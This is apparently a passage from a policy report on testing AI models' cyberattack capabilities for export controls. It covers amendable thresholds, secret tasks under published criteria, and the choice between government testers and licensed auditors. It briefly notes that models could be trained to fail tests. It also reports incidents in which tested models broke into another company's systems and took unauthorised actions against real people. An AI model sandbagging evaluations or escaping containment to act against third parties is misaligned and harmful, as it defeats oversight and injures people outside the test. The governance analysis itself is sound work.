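Governments can act faster alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security put its November 2026 rule on remote access into force the day it was published and invited comments for the following 60 days. In the EU, the European Commission can quickly amend technical details through delegated acts, without new legislation, and did so seven times between September 2021 and December 2025 to keep the dual-use list up to date. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the same procedure in the EU's AI Act and suggest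 that an expert panel meet regularly to revise thresholds.

In the illustrative entry, legislators would therefore fix the definition of the capability and the burden of proof, which should last. The tasks will become outdated, so a technical panel could replace them every six months. Reaching 20% on a harder suite would take more ability, however, so before each change the panel would have to run the same models on the old and new versions and adjust the limit to represent the same ability as before.

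Testing a model can be quicker than changing the law. In *Red Lines*, CNAS calls on the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model release within 72 hours. Major releases would include new model families, such as Qwen3 after Qwen2, and significant upgrades. The department would announce in advance which developers it covers, use a standard set of tests drawn up with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and give classified findings to officials within 96 hours. CNAS puts the cost at $10–20 million a year.

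The government has been far slower. By June 2026 it had published three assessments of Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) counted five by August, about one every four months since January 2025. CNAS says the department published its first three reports weeks or months after finishing the evaluations, so much of the delay seems to have been administrative.

An assessment 72 hours after release comes too late to stop anyone from downloading the weights. The minimum set of tests that CNAS proposes also covers agent hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship, none of which measures how well a model attacks computers. The timetable is still encouraging for a control entry, because if a government laboratory can test a model within three days of release, it could also test it beforehand and would delay the developer by less than a week.

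### Secret tests and published law

A test loses its value when developers know the answers, because they could train a model on the tasks or, if they wanted a low score, train it to fail. But people who must obey a law are entitled to know what it requires.

In the United States, the June 2026 executive order already directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for designating a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A capability threshold for cyberattacks may therefore already exist, but it triggers only a voluntary review.

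Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that developers cannot "see or contest" the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). The review is voluntary, but a company cannot refuse the label. The terms of the review are also secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework applies to closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined. Smaller companies feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the firms that had attended the briefing.

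These objections apply much more strongly to a secret rule than to secret tasks. A government can publish the definition of the capability, the kinds of software in the suite, the scoring method, the token budget and the limit, and keep only the individual tasks secret, just as students know an exam's syllabus but not its questions. Developers could estimate their score on the practice tasks, and the government could publish each old suite when it expired so that outsiders could check whether the tasks had been fair. A developer who disputed a result could have an independent expert with a security clearance examine the records.

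A related reform being developed in the Federation of American Scientists' AI safety fellowship would add independent assessment and published criteria for the trusted partners who get early access under the order (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026).

### Who runs the test

Exporters normally classify their own products, which works well for a valve. But a developer that runs a capability test on its own model is the party with the most to gain from a low score. Developers could reasonably run the practice tasks themselves, but someone else should run the secret ones.

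CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious American candidate. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that it has completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, and that developers sometimes supply versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI has therefore already done most of what the effort clause would require, apart from the further training. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, wants a civilian body in this role because she believes AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus.

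Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes an alternative, proposed in two draft bills in Congress, in which licensed private auditors would examine models. This would add capacity quickly, but auditors who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. The government could weaken that incentive by assigning an auditor to each model instead of letting the developer choose.

Private testers would also need strict rules on containment. Nolan reports that a configuration error by the security firm Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a cyber test, and the model broke into another company's systems. Government testers have had similar trouble. In the UK institute's July 2026 tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

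Within a group of allied states, exporters might also choose the laboratory that gives the most favourable result. Suppose a model scores 16% on 400 tasks at an American laboratory and 21% on another 400 at a British one, a difference that chance alone could explain. Under the illustrative entry, the American result would exempt the model from licensing, since its upper bound is 19.0%, while the British result would require a licence. If all official runs count, the combined score is 18.5% on 800 tasks, with an upper bound of 20.8%, and the model needs a licence in both countries.
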